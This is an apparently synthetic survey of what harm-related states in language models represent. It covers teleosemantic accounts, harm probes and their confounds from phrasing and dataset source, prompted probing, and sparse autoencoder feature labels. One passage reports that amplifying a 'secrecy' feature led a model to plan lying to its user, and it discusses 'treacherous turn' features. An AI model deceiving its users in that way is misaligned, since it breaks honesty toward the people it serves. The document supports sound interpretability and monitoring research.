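Manufactured things usually have functions because people make or use them for a purpose. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) applies this to AI models. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component's function is what it contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. They didn't know that minerals in it formed tiny plates that resist cracking, but forming those plates was still the minerals' function.

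The paper argues that this approach suits interpretability better than training history does, because researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs in its present use. It also fits how engineers talk about false alarms. But it makes content depend on the customer. If a children's website uses a model to screen out crime fiction, the poison state is correct when it fires on a murder mystery, but if a publisher uses the same model to help novelists, the same activation is an error. Users may also have opposite aims, since an attacker may want a recipe that the developer wants the model to withhold, so the theory needs a rule for whose intentions count. Deployment functions also don't meet Petersen's requirement that a theory of content explain how a state can be wrong "by its own lights", without relying on an outside interpreter.

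### What pretraining and safety training reward

If training fixes content, the two main stages of training may point to different contents. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(next token | earlier tokens)

If someone on a forum asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with ammonia and the reply is "Sure, I do it all the time", pretraining on this exchange makes a model more likely to produce that reply. The loss doesn't depend on whether the mixture gives off toxic gas, which it does. Williams concludes that a model's task in pretraining is to produce probable text, whether or not the text is true.

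A pretrained model might still track real danger because doing so helps it predict text. Williams imagines a model that imitates someone who knows little geography by starting from the correct capitals and then altering them. A model could similarly write a reckless character by first working out what is dangerous. But it could equally well write the character from word statistics alone, and knowing that its task is prediction does not show which method it uses.

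Safety training often relies on people who compare pairs of answers. In direct preference optimisation, one common method, the loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of its probability under the current model minus the logarithm of its probability before this stage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how close the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If the rater prefers a warning about toxic gas to "Sure, I do it all the time", training makes the warning more likely. Williams thinks this kind of training selects against bad answers because of what they mean. But the formula has no term for harm, which affects the loss only by influencing the rater's choice.

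### Whether model states reach the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states of language models do represent things outside language. On their account, such a state must carry information about the world, and training must have selected it for doing so. The information can be indirect. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet they can still think about it. Language models learn about it in much the same way, from people's writing. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that this indirect contact is no obstacle, but holds that the difficulty is whether training can give a model functions directed at the world.

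Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world, mainly because of preference training. When raters favour true answers, training strengthens states that help the model give them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They add that training for harmlessness is arguably directed at the world too, because it involves avoiding outputs with bad consequences, but they consider factual accuracy the clearest case.

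Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pretraining. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its activations for whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When they edited the activations to switch a square from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce this kind of tracking only in limited domains, and they note that games have fixed pieces and strict rules. Harm has neither, so Othello-GPT is weak evidence that pretraining alone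 produces a state about harm.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) uses teleosemantics to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that the vectors and features of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of outputs. On this view, a "harmfulness" direction would first represent patterns in how people write about harm and, after safety training, what people believe is harmful. The paper argues that a model can still be competent about the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without states directed at the world.

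*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu argues that training selects language models for adequate language, and that any connection to the world this involves comes from the human raters.

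The two sides disagree most clearly about mistakes that all the raters share. Suppose every rater believes an herbal remedy is safe when it damages the liver. Training rewards the model for recommending the remedy, and a state in the model represents it as harmless. That state is wrong if it is about harm, but right if it is about what people believe to be harmful.

The critics can argue that the frog's own history distinguishes flies from pellets, because pellets do not feed a frog. Nothing in preference training distinguishes a safe remedy from one that raters wrongly think is safe, since nobody checks whether anyone fell ill. Defenders can reply that natural selection also depends on flies only indirectly. It depends on how many offspring frogs leave, and eating flies helps explain that number. In the same way, the fact that poison kills helps explain why raters reject recipes for it.

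The reply is convincing for poison, where beliefs are accurate and easy to trace to the facts, but less so for the remedy, where the raters' belief, not the facts, explains the reward. It would be hard to settle this by experiment. If the model's state marked the remedy as harmful despite the ratings, the model might have learned this from chemists' writing, and the critics would count that as another human belief. Training that tests outputs against physical results would be different. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot-control models that learn partly from whether their actions succeed. Preference training on chat answers has no comparable check for harm.

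### Describing and directing

All of this treats the state as having descriptive content, such as "this request is harmful", which is true or false. The state could instead have directive content, such as "refuse", which can be ignored but can't be false. Petersen likewise distinguishes states that represent how the world is from states that represent how the system would like it to be. The label "coming refusal" is ambiguous because it could stand for the instruction "refuse" or the description "the model is about to refuse". If the state stays active during a successful jailbreak, the description is false, while the instruction has only failed to take effect.

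Some signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by climbing trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. Following Millikan, Papineau distinguishes the producer of a call from its consumer, the monkey that responds. The consumer's behaviour determines the call's content, because a call is true when that behaviour would help the monkey survive. The leopard call therefore both reports a leopard and directs the listener to climb. Millikan named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations.

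A chat model could have a state that is part description and part directive. If only the part of the model that produces refusals uses this state, it is true whenever refusing is appropriate. Since developers train models to refuse whatever the developers' rules forbid, the description would be closer to "policy forbids this" than to "this is harmful". If the model also used the state outside refusals, "harmful" would fit better, and the state would be less of a directive because no single action would follow from it. Landau and Keren recommend mechanistic analysis, which traces how a model's components interact, partly because a state's content depends on which later components use it.

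### Whose standard of harm

In the dialogue, Petersen considers an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. People can call this a mistake only because they have a "background standard" that the label is for real cats. Nearly everyone shares that standard, but people disagree about what counts as harm, partly because their values differ. Two labellers might see a request for the least risky dose of an illegal drug and agree on every fact, including who is likely to read the answer and what those readers will do. One could still mark the request as harmful because answering would make drug use easier, and the other could mark it as harmless because answering would prevent overdoses. A researcher who then says that the model's harm state fired wrongly on this request has sided with the second labeller.

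Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate language that its makers construct. If so, the makers' standard is part of what the model represents, and "harmful" would be short for "harmful according to this developer". Even this may be too simple, because developers often combine the judgements of many people. Suppose one rater counts only the risk of injury, another only lawbreaking and a third only indecency, and the developer uses the majority label. A request is then labelled harmful if it meets at least two of the three criteria. A state that matched this rule perfectly would represent something that none of the raters means by "harmful". Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more general possibility that the contents of a model's representations are partly "alien" and do not match human concepts.

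To tell which standard a state matches, researchers need requests that would be labelled differently under different standards, like the one about drug doses. They also have to record which standard each labeller used.

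## What probes trained on harmful prompts detect

Probes are the easiest way to collect evidence about whether a model represents harm. If a simple classifier can sort harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations, the activations must differ in a way that correlates with the labels. Harm probes often sort test requests with more than 98% accuracy. But a probe that detects alarming words or the typical phrasing of harmful prompts could score just as well, and several studies suggest that many harm probes partly rely on these cues.

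### Training a harm probe

To train a linear probe for harm, researchers take the activations x of labelled requests and fit weights w and an offset b in the formula

score = w · x + b

so that harmful requests score above zero and harmless ones below. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on requests they kept out of training.

Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of requests that fall on the correct side of the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Moving the threshold changes the accuracy but not the AUC.

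A high score on new requests meets at most Harding's information condition, and only for requests like those in the test. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, state this limit for their own harm probes, and it also applies to probes for deception. They also trained a probe to predict whether a request was longer than the median for its class. It reached an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94 at the last token before the answer, but this isn't evidence that the models base any decision on a request's length.

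### A probe that mixes harm with phrasing

An invented model shows how a probe can pass its test and still be wrong about simple cases. Each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 2 for requests phrased as "how to" questions and 0 for all others. In the training data every harmful request is a how-to question and no harmless one is, so the harmful mean is (1, 2) and the harmless mean is (0, 0). Subtracting the means and dividing by the length gives the direction

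d = (1, 2) / √5 ≈ (0.45, 0.89)

The harmful mean projects to 2.24 and the harmless mean to 0, so the threshold is the midpoint, 1.12. The probe makes no mistakes on new requests from the same two collections, but it does make mistakes on other requests.

| Request | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb" | (1, 2) | 2.24 | Flagged, correctly |
| "How to make bread" | (0, 2) | 1.79 | Flagged, wrongly |
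| The message about the grandmother's bank card | (1, 0) | 0.45 | Missed |
| "Name three rivers in France" | (0, 0) | 0 | Passed, correctly |

No threshold can flag the bank card message without also flagging the bread request, because the bread request scores higher. A threshold of 0.3 would flag both, and a threshold of 2 would flag neither.

The first number in this model's activations shows perfectly whether a request is harmful. The original probe made errors because phrasing predicted the label in its training data just as well as harm did. If the researcher trains only on how-to questions, the means are (1, 2) and (0, 2), the direction is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The new probe classifies all four requests correctly from the same activations.

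### How real probes fail

Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin, trained on the last layer's activation at the last token. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

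Accuracy fell sharply on collections the probes had not been trained on. Across the seven models and two training sets, the probes correctly flagged 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, both standard collections of harmful requests. They did better on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, where they correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts as harmless.

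Wang and colleagues then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short phrases occur in a prompt. On prompts from the same collections as the training data, these classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. The test was therefore too easy to show whether the probes detected harm or relied on word frequencies, though this doesn't prove that they were counting words. The probes also reached 94% to 98% accuracy on activations from the models' first layer, even though that layer does very little processing beyond looking up the tokens.

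In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the probes on "cleaned" prompts like the bread prompt from the first section, which should be labeled "harmless". They then had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts while keeping their innocent meaning. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Harmful prompts in training | Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | New prompts from the training collections | Both kinds | 99.5% |
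| BeaverTailsEval | Dolly | Harmless | 86.0% |
| BeaverTailsEval | HarmBench | Harmful | 29.0% |
| BeaverTailsEval | AdvBench | Harmful | 41.7% |
| AdvBench | AdvBench, original | Harmful | 99.5% |
| AdvBench | AdvBench, cleaned | Harmless | 20.6% |
| AdvBench | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | Harmless | 96.0% |

The probe's accuracy of 20.6% on the cleaned prompts means it flagged about 79% of them as malicious. Results were similar for the other models and collections, with accuracies of 8% to 37% on cleaned prompts and 83% to 100% after paraphrasing. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the support vector machine on the cleaned prompts.

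In a separate test, the probes misclassified 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* as harmful. These prompts use alarming words in innocent ways. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

The experiment shows clearly that phrasing alone can set off an alarm. It is weaker evidence that the probes detected nothing else. In the invented example, the bomb request and the bread request both exceed the threshold, but the bomb request scores higher because the direction includes some harm. Comparing each prompt's score with its cleaned version's score would reveal such a gap, which accuracy on the cleaned prompts can't. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would also help, since a probe that had learned the style of AdvBench would pass those too.

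### When the threshold is at fault

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share that scores above its threshold. That share can fall sharply even if the probe ranks prompts as well as before. Suppose harmful requests score 5 in training and harmless ones score 1, with the threshold at 3. If every request in a new collection scores 3 points lower, the harmful ones score 2 and the harmless ones −2. The AUC is still 1, but the probe classifies every harmful request as harmless.

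In practice, thresholds shift between datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts. At that threshold, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark written by other researchers, although their AUC on it was 0.67 to 0.84. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that the best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

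A wrong threshold cannot explain all of the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed. In nine of their fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. For example, the larger Gemma model's probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. This could not have happened if the probes had still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones and only the threshold had been wrong. Some of the probes had learned something that accompanied harm in one collection of prompts but not in another.

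### Datasets that give away their labels

Many standard datasets contain only harmful prompts, like AdvBench, or only harmless ones, like Dolly, so anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Fomin measured how easily a prompt's dataset can be identified, using 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and attempts to plant hidden instructions in a model's input. A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified the correct dataset with 89% accuracy, compared with under 6% for guessing.

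Fomin also trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B the AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the probe was trained on other prompts from every dataset. Across four models the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. An AUC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so the probes had also learned something that carries over to new datasets.

Information about a prompt's source apparently overlaps with information about malice, so removing the clues to the source can also make a probe less accurate. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. *When Benchmarks Lie* does not attribute the whole drop to dataset shortcuts, because deleting the 14 SAE features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the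 results.

Cao and colleagues found the same problem in their own data. Their probes had AUCs of at least 0.998 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca. With other sources, the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary requests, and between 0.67 and 0.93 against harmless OR-Bench prompts written to sound harmful. They attribute part of the near-perfect separation to where the prompts came from.

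### What the probe learned and what the model represents

Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and its weights depend on the training prompts as much as on the model. If a probe flags the bread prompt, its direction doesn't purely represent harmfulness, but another direction in the same activations might. To argue that a model has no information about harm, researchers would have to show that every plausible probe fails, including probes trained on data in which phrasing and vocabulary don't predict the label.

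Wang and colleagues also attribute the failure to the probes. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, and the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. But these are obvious cases, and a model that relied on alarming words could do nearly as well. Asking the same question about the cleaned prompts would be more informative. The question's wording also matters, because they told the models to answer yes if a prompt was "harmful, unethical, illegal, or encourages wrongdoing", which combines several of the candidate contents.

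Training a probe on prompts that control for vocabulary gives better evidence. Tsatsos did this with *XSTest*, using activations from four base models, which have had no chat training, and testing the probes on types of prompt absent from their training data. The probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The safe prompts that had caused so many false alarms for Wang and colleagues were therefore largely separable from unsafe ones. The two studies used different models and tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports attributing those false alarms to the earlier probes' training data.

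The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where Tsatsos found AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 for the same kind of probe and 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Even probes trained on well-matched prompts seem to respond partly to the appearance of harm.

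Probes have been more successful at distinguishing harm from an upcoming refusal. Cao and colleagues further trained eight chat models on ordinary data, such as general instructions and maths problems, producing 138 new versions. Many of these refused much less, and one complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The original models' probes, applied without retraining at the last token of the request, still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. If the probes had been detecting an upcoming refusal, their scores should have dropped in the versions that mostly complied.

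At the last token before the answer, the scores did fall along with refusals. In the versions whose refusals had weakened, the probe at this position missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at its original threshold, though its AUC stayed at 0.981 or higher. So what a probe detects can depend on its position, and the probe at the end of the request is the better candidate for detecting harmfulness. The experiment can't rule out that the probes detect words or phrasing instead, because further training changed neither the prompts nor their sources. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information at either position.

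### Asking the model to classify the prompt

In prompted probing, researchers try to get a clearer signal by adding an instruction after the user's message and reading the activation at the end of that instruction. Tillman and Mossing introduced the technique on a version of GPT-4o. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin tested which part of the instruction helps, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and always tested each probe on a dataset it had not been trained on.

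One instruction was for the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another required the same format but with the unexplained labels A and B. Other additions were only a request to read carefully or an irrelevant fact about the ocean. The table shows by how many points each addition changed the average AUC compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
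|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction improved the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well on Llama and Gemma. The real labels helped mainly when David and Fomin set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. At that threshold, the share of malicious prompts detected on Llama rose by 19.6 points with the real labels and fell by 8.4 points with A and B.

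In Gemma, the improvement seems to come from a more consistent difference between malicious and benign activations across sources of attacks. David and Fomin computed a separate malicious-minus-benign direction for each source. Without added text, these directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Adding a classification instruction raised the average to 0.90, so a direction learned from some attacks worked much better on others. Llama and Qwen had less to gain because their directions already transferred well.

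David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that the probe reads true harmfulness, and they cite Wang and colleagues' findings as a reason for caution. The labels A and B also worked, so the word "malicious" in the instruction can't explain the result. But the probe may still not be reading a general concept of malice. A model told to sort inputs into two unexplained classes might default to a distinction its safety training made prominent, or the format might make every property of the input easier to read. To distinguish these possibilities, David and Fomin propose applying the same instruction to something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task.

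*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that estimate and control models' internal states, warns that when a prompt asks for a safety verdict, a probe may simply detect the answer the model is preparing to give. That makes the probe a useful monitor, but it doesn't show that the model would have judged the request's safety without being asked.

### Controls for a claim about content

Matched pairs are the most direct protection against confounds. The two prompts in a pair differ in harm and as little else as possible, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". But matching controls only for the properties that are matched. Cao and colleagues compared 202 pairs of requests with equal word counts and still found an AUC of at least 0.999. Length can't explain that result, but source could, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections.

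A classifier that sees only the text offers a quick check on whether the harmful and harmless prompts are well matched. *ObserverBench* dropped one of its test sets because a word-count classifier solved it as well as the activation probe did. Writing more examples of the same kind would not have helped. A later study by the same team kept the requested action the same and changed only whether the user had authorization for it.

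Tests for policy violations need a similar design. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes and guard models, which are separate models that screen text for violations. In one example, the rule required a company to delete data within ninety days, and the company had kept it for four hundred. A guard model correctly flagged the case, but it still did so after the researchers removed the rule. Deleting or swapping rules did not change the accuracy of any guard model or probe in the study. A direction from such a probe apparently tracks a general impression of wrongdoing, so "what policy forbids" would be the wrong label for it.

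To prevent this, Sadhu and colleagues crossed two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require deleting data within ninety days and the other keeping it for at least a year. Deleting it after sixty days obeys only the first rule, and deleting it after four hundred days obeys only the second. Neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the label, so a probe has to combine them. The same design would work for harm, with requests that are dangerous in one context and harmless in another.

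Control tasks address a different problem, which is that a powerful probe may memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. Nothing in the language connects a word to its random label, so the probe has to memorise the pairing. They define selectivity as

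selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and predicted the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This overstates what selectivity shows about harm probes. The invented probe that mixes harm with phrasing would be highly selective, because it would do no better than chance on new requests with random labels, but it would still flag the request about bread.

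Researchers can also train the same probe on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. This model has learned nothing about harm, so anything the probe detects comes from the tokens themselves. Researchers need this baseline alongside control tasks because low accuracy on a control task can reflect the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy falls substantially when the probe is trained on a random model's activations. Harm probes have scored highly even on an untrained OLMo model. If a probe does only slightly better on the trained model, most of its score can be explained without anything the model learned.

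## How learned features get labels such as "violence" or "deception", and how the labels are tested

Unlike a harm probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. That removes one source of confounds but leaves the researcher with thousands or millions of unnamed features. The usual evidence for a name such as "violence" is a short list of passages that strongly activate the feature. The list can't show which violent passages fail to activate the feature, or how the feature affects the model's output.

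### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the active features. For an activation x, the strength of feature i is

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

and the rebuilt activation is

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Each d_i is a vector of length 1, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make this loss as small as possible on average:

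loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some newer designs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

The loss does not reward features for being understandable to people, but researchers hope that understandable features are also the most efficient way to rebuild the activation. Each feature has one vector, w_i, that determines when it is active, and another, d_i, that determines what it then adds to the reconstruction. A label based on the passages that activate a feature describes only when it is active.

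### Writing a label and scoring it

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the standard automated procedure to label and test 200 randomly chosen features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short label, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the label and 100 passages, and predicted which ones activated the feature. Half of the passages activated it at varying strengths, and the other half were random passages on which it was inactive. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so 0.5 is chance. Labels for one ordinary SAE, trained on Gemma-2-2B, averaged 0.90.

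A wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a feature responds to the word "kill", but the passages that activate it most strongly are mostly about murder, so the labeller calls it "violence". In the test, 45 of the 50 activating passages describe violence and 5 are about stopping computer processes. One of the 50 random passages describes violence without using "kill". Using the label, the second model gets 45 + 49 = 94 of the 100 predictions right, a score of 0.94. If the researcher replaced the random passages with 50 violent ones that don't contain "kill", the model would wrongly predict that the feature is active on all of them, and the score would fall to 0.45.

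### *Scaling Monosemanticity* and its harm-related features

The best-known harm-related labels come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Earlier work had used much smaller models. The researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

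Researchers tested whether one feature represented errors in code by ruling out other labels that fit the first example, a misspelt variable name in Python. The feature also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It was active on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos. When the researchers raised its strength on correct code, the model produced an error message.

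Templeton and colleagues also found features for biological weapons, scam emails, secrecy, and coups and "treacherous turns". Raising the secrecy feature's activation made the model write out a plan to lie to the user. A more general feature was active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The researchers estimated that this feature contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in the model's reply to a user who asked how to make methamphetamine. The feature could represent harmfulness, but policy violations or offensive subject matter would explain these findings equally well. It is less likely to represent an upcoming refusal, because the SAE's training text contained no chats in which an assistant might refuse.

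Some labels go beyond what the examples support. One feature is labeled "treacherous turn", which in AI safety means that an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. The feature's top passages include one about a company that changes its conduct after an acquisition and another about a prosecutor who might go back on a promise. "Betrayal" would describe them at least as well, and a model trained on many stories of betrayal should be expected to have features for it. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, distinguishing between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". They added that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

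Other groups have since trained SAEs on GPT-4 and open models, and have used them to look for "persona" features after harmful fine-tuning. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to check whether their features matched the model's own computations, and much of the later research is about this problem.

### What the top examples leave out

A label can fit a feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues chose four features because their meanings looked straightforward. For about 1,000 activations of each feature, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the passage matched the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations nearly always matched, but weaker ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

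Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation might mean the model is less confident that the concept is present, or that the passage is about something related. It might also come from interference between features, a fault in the SAE or a slightly wrong label. They were not very concerned, because strong activations affect the model most. Weak activations may matter more for harm. A fraud feature might be only weakly active on a request like the polite message about the grandmother's bank card, and the message would then never appear in a list of the feature's top examples.

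A list of activating passages also leaves out passages about the concept where the feature stays inactive. Templeton and colleagues found these misses harder to measure than false alarms, because measuring them requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature was active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

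An SAE feature labelled "violence" is likely to miss some violent cases, for two known reasons. One is feature splitting, in which a small SAE has a single feature for violence but a larger one has separate features for war, assault and domestic abuse. The other is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. In an invented example where each activation is two numbers, violence in general has the activation (1, 0), and stabbings, which are always violent, have (1, 1).

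| Features | Strengths on a stabbing | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Violence" (1, 0) and "stabbing" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| "Violence" (1, 0) and "stabbing" (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both sets of features reconstruct every activation exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favors it. Its "violence" feature does not activate on stabbings. Every passage that does activate the feature is violent, so its label would pass a test for false alarms, but a monitor built on the feature would miss every stabbing.

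*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes these problems precise by treating a concept as a set of examples. A feature detects a concept if it is active on essentially all of the concept's examples, and separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else. A feature that is active on all tigers and all cars detects "tiger", but someone labelling it from the examples that activate it would call it "tiger or car". Which feature and concept get matched can therefore depend on whether the search starts from the concept or the feature.

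### Seventy-five features from harmful and harmless prompts

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) labelled harm-related features to study how training examples change refusals. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using about 67,000 harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. They then measured each feature on 11,000 prompts and kept the features whose average strength differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts. Of these 75 features, 25 were stronger on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

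GPT-5.4-mini wrote each feature's label from the eight prompts that activated the feature most, the eight that activated it least, and six that activated it much more than they activated the other features in its group. The last set should help distinguish features that would look alike from a simple list of prompts. Along with the label, the model had to list what the feature did not respond to and any exceptions. It labeled one feature "Abuse/harassment and humiliating-harm requests", and the 50 prompts that activated that feature most were all harmful.

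Two researchers rated the labels of 25 randomly chosen features against each feature's top 50 prompts:

| Score | What the label covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | A minor topic, missing the most common one |
| 0.33 | One of several equally common topics |
| 0.66 | The clearly most common topic or topics |
| 1 | More than 90% of the topics |

The average score was 0.766. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.648, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These are respectable figures for short labels, but a label can score 0.66 and still fail to describe more than half of the top prompts. The score also doesn't measure missed cases, because the raters looked only at top prompts.

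The selection has the same weakness as probes, since most of the harmful prompts came from different collections than the harmless ones. Habibi and colleagues warn that a feature could pass the threshold by tracking a surface pattern, such as imperative phrasing or a formal tone. Several labels suggest this happened, including "Short imperative instruction framing" and "Weak surface-form template detector". The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini also included whether the feature was stronger on harmful or harmless prompts, which may have encouraged labels about harm.

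Other features had no single theme. One responded to requests for conspiracy stories, such as a faked moon landing, and also to requests for email subject lines. The label "misinformation" would fit only the harmful prompts.

Habibi and colleagues then used all 75 features to predict whether the model would refuse. On harmful prompts, the predictions were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Most of the features with the largest weights were active on harmful content, yet their activation predicted that the model would comply. The model refused 36.9% of prompts that moderately activated a feature for generalisations about religious and ethnic groups, but only 26.7% of those that activated it strongly. "Coming refusal" would therefore be the wrong label for this feature. Predictions from activations can't show whether the feature has any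 effect on refusals.

### Labels for what a feature does

An input-based label describes what activates a feature, and an output-based label describes what the feature makes the model more likely to write. The two can differ for the same feature. If a feature is active on threats and makes the word "police" more likely, the labels "threat" and "police" each accurately describe part of what it does.

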